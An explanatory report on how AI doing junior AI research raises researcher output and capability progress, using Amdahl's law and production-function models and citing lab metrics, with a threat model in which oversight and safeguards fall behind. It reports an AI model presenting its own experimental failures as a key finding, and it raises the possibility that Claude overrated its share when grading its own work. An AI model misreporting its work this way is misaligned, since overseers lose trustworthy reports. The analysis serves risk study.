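# How automating junior AI research speeds up capability progress, and why the speed is a risk

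## What junior research is and what happens when AI does it

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now delegate much of their research to those models. The models write code, run experiments and report results, while people decide what to work on. Some researchers argue that this division of labour is enough to make AI capabilities advance faster, and that the speed is dangerous because people cannot supervise, test and respond at the same rate. Their argument concerns companies where people are still in charge, not the further possibility of AI designing its own successors.

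### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Training one takes two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the second stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

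Before each large training run, researchers have to work out what should go into it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the steps: researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the ideas that worked into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

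Most of this work looks routine rather than inventive. In *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 newsletter essay, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes the field as advancing mostly by repeating one cycle: take a system that works, scale up its data or computing power, see what breaks, fix it, and scale again. Ideas that change the field, such as the Transformer (the network design behind current frontier models), arrive years apart. Many of the daily tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, would take a person a few hours. Whether this picture is right matters because the more AI research resembles debugging, the more of it today's models can do. Clark grants that intuition still helps researchers choose which experiments to vary, and that AI cannot yet produce radical new ideas.

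### Who sets the goal

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, sorts work into three levels by seniority. New employees carry out a task that someone else specified ("The export button isn't working, please fix it"). With experience, they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on, such as what a team should build next quarter.

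Junior research is work on the lower two rungs, where somebody else has set the goal. It includes writing code, running specified experiments, fixing faults and reporting results. The top rung is direction-setting, which means choosing which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. People in the field call good judgement about these choices "research taste". Junior research can be hard, and senior staff do plenty of it. Tracing a fault through a cluster of thousands of machines, for example, may require years of experience, but it is still junior research because somebody else set the goal.

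The boundary of junior research is blurry in practice, since anyone running an experiment also decides, hour by hour, what to try next and whether to believe a number. Anthropic tested how well its Claude models make these small choices. It picked 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had gone off on a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time, which makes them a poor substitute for a researcher's better decisions.

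In a larger trial from April 2026, the division of labour was nearly complete. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents (models that act on a computer over many steps) an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between what the weak supervisor managed alone and what the strong model managed when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. This was a substantial contribution, because an agent with a numerical score to improve needs much less judgement about which results matter. The winning method also failed to carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

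Researchers had expected automation to come in this order. In interviews about their own work for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), they said engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

### How far automation has gone

Economists who study automation often use O*NET, a catalogue of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks, but its entries for computer research are too broad to use here. The research group Epoch AI provides the most detailed measure in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides more than sixty tasks into six groups: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The paper rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI does. Anthropic has since adopted the scale, with the labels AL0 to AL5.

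| Level | Short name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI helps with the odd lookup or with polishing text; the work itself stays the same |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
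| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement |

Epoch calls its own ratings "quite subjective". It also warns that a list of tasks based on how people do research would miss any progress AI systems made by a quite different route.

Anthropic built an index on this scale and released it on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the index was built. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and grouped them into 542 nodes at several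 levels of detail, 378 of them at the most specific level. Claude then investigated how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation levels. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above, but none of it reached AL5.

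Claude therefore did most of the rating of its own work. If the model tends to overrate its part in a task, the investigator and the evaluator may well both do so, and neither would correct the other. A steady bias would distort the 26% more than the rise since February, which is too steep to be explained by generous rating unless the rating itself changed. Anthropic treats the index as a prototype and plans to bring in outside evaluators with access to its internal data.

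The word "leads" can also be misread. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the worry behind the index as AI starting to make the more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. Epoch's definition of AL4 requires much less, because a person still makes the request and approves the output. An AL4 rating on a coding task therefore describes junior research done with little supervision. Only an AL4 rating on one of the "deciding" tasks would mean that AI had taken over setting the direction of research, and the 26% figure does not separate those tasks from the others.

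OpenAI has published something closer to that breakdown. It sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents by Epoch's categories and found that every kind of work grew between January and August 2026, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. Volume of text is a rough measure, since a decision that redirects a month of work can fit in a paragraph. Still, the finding agrees with OpenAI's own account, in which people set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

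OpenAI had made automating junior research an explicit target. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could plausibly have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first goal. It defines a research intern as an AI system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. Altman repeated the claim at the company's developer conference later that month (Constantin, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, 2026).

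OpenAI set this goal, defined it and did the measuring. In its figures for the preceding six months, more than half of the intern's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. This fits the definition, which refers to human direction, and most human interns need as much help. But it means each extra agent takes up some of a person's attention. The 2028 goal is different. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as a system that could set its own research questions, which would include direction-setting in its work.

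Nearly all of this evidence is public because a company chose to release it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes such releases as patchy and the existing evidence as insufficient to forecast where automation will lead.

### Three futures, and the one in the middle

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls, perhaps because good research judgement cannot come from more data and computing power, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the work of AI development while people continue to set directions and judge results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In the third, AI systems design and build their successors, and the supply of computing power largely determines the pace.

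Anthropic thinks the first is unlikely and that we are probably heading into the second. Its argument for the second does not require AI to ever acquire research taste. If setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work and AI does the rest, people can spend most of their time setting direction, and each can steer far more work than before. The company calls this the "conservative reading" of its evidence and says it implies "compounding acceleration". Calling it conservative seems fair, but the argument does not show that the acceleration would compound. A researcher who steers five times as much work has gained a factor of five once. For the gain to compound, each round of better models would have to raise that factor again.

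### The argument as a chain

Set out in steps, the argument from junior research to danger runs as follows.

1. AI systems take over most junior research at a company, so its researchers get more research work done.
2. Because more research work gets done, capability progress (the rate at which the best models become able to do more) goes faster.
3. Supervision, testing, safety research and law do not speed up by as much, so they fall further behind what the models can do.

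Each step can fail even if the others hold. The first would fail if writing instructions and checking output took up the hours people saved. Anthropic already reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

Mistakes with the numbers are most common at the second step. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines the speed-up of research labour, which this report calls researcher uplift, by a thought experiment in which AI help counts as fivefold if it is as useful to the company as having its employees work five times faster. The post points out that a fivefold uplift need not make research go five times faster, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and AI assistance does not supply more of it. The overall speed-up, meaning how many times faster AI help makes capability progress, is therefore usually much smaller. There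 is some evidence that this speed-up has begun. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI itself.

The third step, a claim about relative speed, is the least settled. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists as open questions whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety research, and whether oversight can keep pace. OpenAI makes the hopeful point that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, but says in the same post that it cannot assume safety will keep up. Two quantities matter here. The oversight gap is the difference between the supervision AI research needs and the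 supervision it gets. The response lag is the time between a new capability appearing and a working safeguard, test or rule being in place for it. If the lag stays at a year while progress doubles in speed, twice as much new capability arrives before the safeguard does.

None of the three steps requires full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors without people. Older statements of the danger often assumed it. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, a journalist's account from 2025, describes a scenario in which companies run thousands or millions of copies of an AI as good as a top human scientist, and progress is so fast that safety checks and regulation cannot keep up. The outcome is the same as in the chain above, but the starting assumption is far stronger. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a critique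 of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, objects that the report's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

Under the weaker assumption, the danger is that human overseers may not have time to find out when they should step in, if each of them answers for ten times as much work as before. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", but in Anthropic's second scenario the overseers remain and can still refuse a training run or stop a project. Clark puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, but a reader who thinks that is far too high can still accept all three steps of this argument.

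## How much more a researcher gets done when AI executes and people choose

When AI takes over execution and the researcher still makes the choices, how much more the researcher gets done depends mostly on how much of their working week execution used to take.

### Amdahl's law

A researcher who works 50 hours a week might spend 5 of them setting direction and 45 on everything else. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, which is about the speedup one employee quoted by Anthropic reports for implementing and testing ideas, the 45 hours shrink to 4.5. The week's work then takes 9.5 hours, so the researcher gets 5.3 times as much done in the same 50 hours. A colleague who spends 25 of the 50 hours setting direction would still need 27.5 hours for a week's work, and so would get only 1.8 times as much done.

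Computer scientists call the rule behind these numbers Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who was thinking about programs that could run only partly in parallel. Let b be the share of time that went on the work AI now speeds up, and g the number of times faster that work becomes. The researcher uplift U is then

U = 1 / ((1 − b) + b/g)

However large g becomes, U cannot exceed 1/(1 − b), which is 10 for the first researcher and 2 for the second. Increasing g from 10 to 100 raises U from 5.3 to 9.2 for the first researcher, but only from 1.8 to just under 2 for the second. Better coding models can do almost nothing more for the second researcher, who needs help with choosing.

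It is easy to get g wrong because it measures the researcher's own hours, not the machine's. An agent that works all night needs its supervisor's time only for briefing it and checking its results. A slow agent that works alone can therefore have a much higher g than a fast one that needs watching. Anthropic writes that doing the work now takes "almost nothing in human time", which would make g enormous and leave direction-setting as the only limit. But the company's own trouble with code review suggests that checking still takes a good deal of time.

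The share b is even harder to measure. Anthropic treats direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work, which would put the ceiling above 10, but it gives no measurement, and getting one would be hard because the boundary of junior research is blurry. The two researchers above differ only in this share, and one gains three times as much as the other.

### When one kind of work can replace another

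Amdahl's law is probably too strict here, because it assumes that every piece of research needs as much choosing as it did before. When execution takes less time and effort, people do more of it and spend less time on judgement. Somebody who can test an idea in an afternoon has no reason to spend two days deciding whether to test it.

Economists handle such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A standard one has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

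Y = [b·E^ρ + (1 − b)·D^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is research output, E is the amount of execution and D the amount of direction-setting. The elasticity of substitution, σ, expresses how easily one input can replace the other. If the researcher divides the week so as to get the most research done, the uplift is

U = [b·g^(σ−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 0, this is Amdahl's law again. As σ approaches 1, the production function approaches the simpler Cobb-Douglas function, Y = E^b × D^(1−b), and the uplift approaches g^b. The formulas give these results for the two researchers above when execution is ten times faster.

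| Elasticity σ | Uplift if direction-setting took 10% of the time | Ceiling | Uplift if it took 50% | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 5.3 | 10 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 100 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 7.9 | none | 3.2 | none |

The rows are fairly close at a tenfold speed-up, but they differ in how high the uplift can eventually go. The second researcher's uplift cannot exceed 2 under Amdahl's law until AI can help with choosing, whereas under Cobb-Douglas it reaches 10 if execution becomes a hundred times faster. People who expect human judgement to hold research back and people who expect it to matter less and less may be assuming different values of σ.

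### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

The most concrete public figure on individual output comes from Anthropic, whose engineers merged on average eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain.

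In a July 2026 post on METR's blog, Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the real gain. The post splits a researcher's job into coding and everything else. This differs from the split between execution and direction-setting, because "everything else" includes meetings, reading and writing up. Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and that AI doesn't help with the rest. Under a Cobb-Douglas model, researchers keep spending half their time on code, so producing eight times as much code means coding has become eight times faster. The overall uplift is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

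Nobody knows how easily code can replace other work in AI research, which is what σ measures. Kwa points out that the estimated uplift is nearly the same whether σ is low or high, because Anthropic reported how much code people produced, not how fast they produced it. If code is a poor replacement for other work (σ = 0.5), researchers respond to faster coding by moving their time to other research. To produce eight times as much code in the little time left for it, they must be coding 23 times faster. If code is a good replacement (σ = 2), they spend more of their time coding, so coding 4.8 times faster is enough.

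| Elasticity σ | Implied speed-up of coding, per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

This stability is partly luck. If M is the factor by which code output rises, a small change in σ has an effect proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2. This is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, which happens to be close to eight. If code output reached twenty times the old level, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.0 at σ = 2, so the uncertainty about σ would matter a great deal.

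The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time that coding used to take. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked, but is substantially uncertain about it. Under Cobb-Douglas, the uplift falls to 1.9 if the share was 30% and rises to 4.3 if it was 70%. It exceeds 2 only if coding took more than a third of working time.

Under Amdahl's law, if code and other work had to go together in fixed proportions and coding took half the time, speeding up coding could at most double the useful code people merge, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. The first row of the table shows that Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code. Kwa infers that the two kinds of work can replace each other to a fair degree. The figure is also consistent with a sceptic's view that the proportions are close to fixed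 and most of the extra code does little for research.

AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where a mistake would have serious consequences. When Kwa models the two separately and gives the high-stakes code a much smaller speedup, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

AI also writes longer code for the same job. In an early-2025 trial, METR randomly assigned programming tasks to be done with or without AI, and the ten developers who did tasks both ways wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with AI. Applying the middle of that range to Anthropic cuts the eightfold rise in code per person to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more of the rise than this. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after, and AI was already writing most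 of the code when that rise began.

Some of the new code does new things that are barely worth doing. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of every dependency in a project and a rework of all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Even useful work is easy to overvalue. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. But nobody was going to spend four years on those fixes, so it would be wrong to count them as four years of extra work.

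Finally, the formulas assume that people divide their time to maximize research progress, but they may instead write code because doing it with an agent is fun. People are also poor judges of their own speed with AI. Developers in a METR trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them by about 20%. Kwa attributes part of that error to inexperience, which no longer applies to Anthropic's staff.

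Nobody in the dispute thinks that eight times the code means anything like eight times the research. Kwa settles on a central estimate of about 2.5 for the uplift. Nate Rush, commenting on a draft, found a twofold uplift plausible but thought Kwa had relied too heavily on a single metric. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real rise in code output is closer to 2.5 times, which gives an uplift of about 1.6 under the Cobb-Douglas model. In the other direction, a modest 1.3-fold boost to work other than coding would raise Kwa's original estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. These are guesses about quantities that Anthropic could measure, and the company could narrow the range considerably by publishing how its researchers now spend their time.

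### Whether progress needs research taste

Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and comes from the cycle of scaling and fixing described earlier. This work is limited by how many experiments researchers can run and how soon they get the results, so faster execution would speed up capability progress even if AI never acquired research taste. A critic could object that if progress comes from choosing the right problem, even an uplift of 2.5 may not advance the field much.

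The best support for the reply comes from a test that Anthropic runs on each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs will get 52 times faster, but it is still fair to compare models on the same task.

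The test doesn't require taste because better simply means faster. A company can put much of its research into this form by choosing a metric and having agents improve it. Someone still has to choose the metric and notice when a better score no longer means a better model.

Experiments that take little of a researcher's time can also make up for poor guesses where no such number exists. Suppose that one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, and one in twenty of a mediocre researcher's. If a test takes a week by hand, the good researcher finds a working idea every five weeks on average, and the mediocre one every twenty. If AI cuts the researcher's time per test to half a day, the mediocre researcher finds one every two weeks, faster than the good researcher did by hand. Taste still matters, because the good researcher with the same AI needs only two and a half days. But a company that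 cannot find more people with taste can still make a lot of progress by running more tests.

Every test uses up compute, and mass testing also lets some worthless ideas through. Suppose every good idea passes its test and one worthless idea in twenty passes by luck. Then about a sixth of the good researcher's apparent successes will be false, compared with nearly half of the mediocre researcher's. Mass testing therefore relies less on one part of research taste, guessing what will work, and more on another, knowing which results to trust. If AI is weak at the second part too, people have to do the checking, and their hours add to the slow part of Amdahl's formula.

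### How good AI's judgement is so far

In the comparison of next steps described earlier, the best Claude model beat the researcher 64% of the time at moments where the researcher had gone astray, but models won only about 20% of the time where the researcher had chosen well. Anthropic picked both sets of moments with hindsight, and in ordinary work nobody knows which kind of moment they are in. At these rates, the best model would win more than half the time overall only if the researcher had gone astray in more than about two thirds of all moments. The judge also knew how the researcher's choice had turned out but could only imagine where the model's would have led, which probably raises the model's win rate in the first set and lowers it in the second.

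These results support asking the model for its opinion more than letting it choose. A researcher who consults the model at every step but makes the final decision might avoid some detours while spending only a few seconds each time. The gain would depend on how well the researcher can tell good suggestions from bad ones, which Anthropic did not test.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which an agent works alone on a whole project. The projects came from the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a warning system that detects when a model for tabular data is losing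 accuracy because the data have changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits and a separate allowance of computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished manuscripts. Humans helped only with logistics such as credentials, one software patch, a deadline extension and a request for clearer prose. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the research was weak, and the authors scored the papers 2 (reject) and 1 (strong reject) out of 6.

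The logs are more informative than the scores. The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and both groups of authors recognised them as close to their own early approaches, but the agents' later decisions were worse. The agent working on the personality question had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. The agent working on the alarm considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, based on small experiments. It then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such alarm was possible. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this inference "a huge leap". Over about fifteen rounds of revision, AI reviewers repeatedly found both agents' drafts inadequate. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their model credits unused.

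A rerun of the second question with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in much the same way, except that it used up its credits in just over two days. Two questions are a very small sample. The graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the verdict is hard to attribute to prejudice, because both papers broke the conference's page limit and an AI reviewer working from the finished draft never recommended acceptance either.

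People wrote this study's question and graded the answer, but nobody chose the agent's direction in between. No one told it at hour five that it was settling too early, which most supervisors would have spotted at a glance. The result is compatible with Anthropic's argument, but it makes the single-digit estimate for direction-setting look optimistic. A researcher who hands over a whole project and comes back in a week may get nothing, so the human share of the work has to include checking in often enough to catch bad decisions. Kirgis and colleagues add that they do not know how much of frontier development consists of open-ended questions like theirs, and how much consists of improving a well-defined metric. If it is nearly all the latter, their agents failed at something the companies seldom need.

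Newer models have the same weakness. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing. This is a high standard, because the test compares the agents with a human success, and most human attempts at a new technique also fail. Still, on this kind of problem, a single good choice helps more than a great deal of execution.

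Epoch AI has also tried giving its own staff's work to AI models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of six models on 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders marked the output against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In the October round, the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*). None of the six met the employee standard, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

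Epoch studies AI and does not build frontier models, so its tasks only partly resemble the work inside Anthropic or OpenAI, but one failure from October would matter at any lab. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The code ran without errors, but anyone who trusted the write-up would have drawn a false conclusion from the experiment.

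A draft that meets two thirds of the requirements can still save time, depending on how long a person takes to find the third it misses. Hong and colleagues point out that someone would have had to reject or revise every one of these outputs. They also removed one task, making a basic chart, because a model now usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step.

This suggests a more realistic number for the first researcher's week. Setting direction still takes a tenth of the original week. Suppose the rest becomes only three times faster, because the researcher spends one hour briefing, checking and redirecting AI for every three hours of work it takes over. Amdahl's law then gives an uplift of 2.5, the same as Kwa's central estimate. If better models cut that hour to twenty minutes, the uplift would rise to about 5, with people still making every decision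 about what to work on.

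## From more research work to more capable models

If AI makes every researcher at a company 2.5 times as productive, the company's models will improve less than 2.5 times as fast. Researchers wait for one another's results and share a limited supply of chips, and they learn nothing from some of the extra experiments.

### Ten times the staff or ten times the speed

Suppose a company could either employ ten times as many researchers or have its current researchers do everything ten times faster. Both would provide ten times as much labor, but hiring would achieve less. Some of the new researchers would duplicate their colleagues' work, and everyone would spend more time coordinating. Hiring also does little to speed up steps that must happen in order, such as designing an experiment that depends on the result of an earlier one.

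Economists express this loss with an exponent between 0 and 1, often written λ. If the number of researchers rises N-fold, the useful work they do rises only N^λ-fold. Making each researcher ten times faster avoids this loss, so it counts as ten times the work.

| λ | Useful work from ten times the staff | Staff needed to match tenfold speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.0 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 100 times |
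| 0.3 | 2.0 times | about 2,150 times |

Running ten agents for every researcher is more like hiring people than making each researcher faster, so the number of agents overstates the gain. Agents may spend less time coordinating than new employees do, since they can read each other's notes in seconds. But ten copies of one model are probably more likely than ten people to try the same idea.

Researcher uplift avoids this problem because it measures speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a tenfold uplift as each researcher thinking, reading, speaking and typing ten times faster, living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. The table suggests why, since at a λ of 0.5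 a company with 4,000 researchers would need 400,000, all as good as the ones it has, for a tenfold speedup.

The computers would still run at normal speed, however, so a one-day training run would seem to take ten days to a researcher living ten times faster.

### Shorter waits between experiments

Speed also matters because research proceeds in rounds. A researcher might need to run eight experiments in a row to get a new training method working, using what they learn from each to design the next. If writing the code takes three days, running it takes one, and analyzing the results takes another, the project lasts 40 working days. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster, each round takes 1.4 days, and the researcher finishes the same eight experiments in about 11 days, 3.6 times as fast.

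Running many experiments at once is an inefficient substitute for quick feedback. If each experiment could come out in three ways, each outcome might call for a different next experiment. To run all eight rounds at once, a company would then have to cover every possible path, which would take 3,280 experiments instead of eight.

Researchers at AI companies expect gains of this kind. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former employees of leading companies said that the main constraint on small experiments is usually the time it takes to code them. AI could also monitor experiments constantly, stop the hopeless ones early and catch subtle mistakes. One interviewee counted it as a bug when a researcher builds an experiment and realises only after seeing the results that the question was misguided. Large experiments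 would gain less, because researchers remove most of the bugs in small-scale trials first.

The time experiments take to run limits the speedup. Even if the coding and analysis took no time, the eight experiments would still take eight days. The sped-up project also needs the same amount of computing as before, but in 11 days instead of 40. If all of a company's researchers sped up like this, the company would need 3.6 times as much experiment compute (the computing power it uses to test research ideas). Without it, experiments would wait in a queue. One of Forethought's interviewees said in March 2024 that such a backlog already existed.

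### The slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland explore how much researchers could achieve if they worked faster but their company got no extra compute. They do this by imagining researchers who are slower than real ones. They compare three companies that use the same total compute, measured in years of work by an H100, an Nvidia chip.

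| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of today's leading companies | Similar to today's leading companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

SlowCorp has plenty of chips, but its staff have only a week to decide how to use them. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. AutomatedCorp has roughly the same labour advantage over NormalCorp as NormalCorp has over SlowCorp. If losing that much labour makes progress at least ten times slower, gaining it should make progress at least ten times faster, and their best guess is about twenty times. If compute alone set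 the pace, SlowCorp would do about as well as NormalCorp, which is hard to believe.

Greenblatt and Lifland already account for the penalty on parallel work. SlowCorp has a fifth as many staff as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has fifty times as many. They assume a λ of 0.7 for the first difference and 0.3 for the second, which makes each worth a factor of about three.

Greenblatt and Lifland concede that the comparison is not perfectly symmetrical. People need time to get started, so a week may be worth much less than a fiftieth of a year. A company also chooses its mix of staff and chips, and moving away from a good mix can hurt more in one direction than in the other. A wheat farmer would lose most of the crop with a hundredth of the usual water but gain little with a hundred times as much. They doubt that this matters much for AI, because the computing available for research grew more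 than ten-million-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and 2025. Since the mix has changed so much, they see no reason to think that today's happens to be the point where extra labour stops helping.

Their other reply is a thought experiment about aliens who think fifty times more slowly than people. To these aliens, a human company would look like AutomatedCorp, and some of them would argue that such speed could not help much. People who make the same argument about AI need evidence that human speed is special.

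The factor of twenty doesn't apply to a company where AI does only the junior research, because AutomatedCorp has automated everything, including direction-setting, and its researchers are as good as the best people alive. Even for full automation, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a lower median of 8 times the 2020–2024 pace, with a range from 2 to 32. Only the point that faster work gets more out of the same chips carries over to automating junior research.

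### Labour to the power 0.55

Greenblatt has also proposed a rough formula for how labour and experiment compute combine:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, measured as speed, and C is experiment compute. Software progress is the rate at which researchers find better methods. With C held fixed, doubling software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour (2^(1/0.55)), and ten times as much labour makes progress only about 3.5 times faster. If that tenfold increase came from hiring, with a λ of 0.5, progress would be less than twice as fast.

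Kwa applies the formula to the uplift of 2.8 implied by Anthropic's code output and calculates that research goes 1.77 times faster. Kwa also points out that compute has been tripling every year, which by itself raises the combined research input about 1.6-fold a year. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, the combined input would rise 5.1-fold, but AI assistance would account for only a factor of two. Some of that increase would offset the growing difficulty of research.

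The exponents are estimates, and the form of the equation matters at least as much as their exact values. The equation is a Cobb-Douglas function, so enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute, although each further reduction in compute takes more labour to offset.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra applies this kind of reasoning in reverse. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Cotra asks how much AI must be speeding up the researchers if it caused that doubling.

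The first step separates better methods from bigger training runs. People in the field call an improvement in method a compute multiplier if it gives the same result as training with several times more computing power. Multiplying training compute by all the accumulated compute multipliers gives effective compute, a common yardstick of capability. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose that compute multipliers normally supply a share s of the growth, and that researchers now find them m times faster while training compute grows as before. The overall speed-up is then

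R = s × m + (1 − s)

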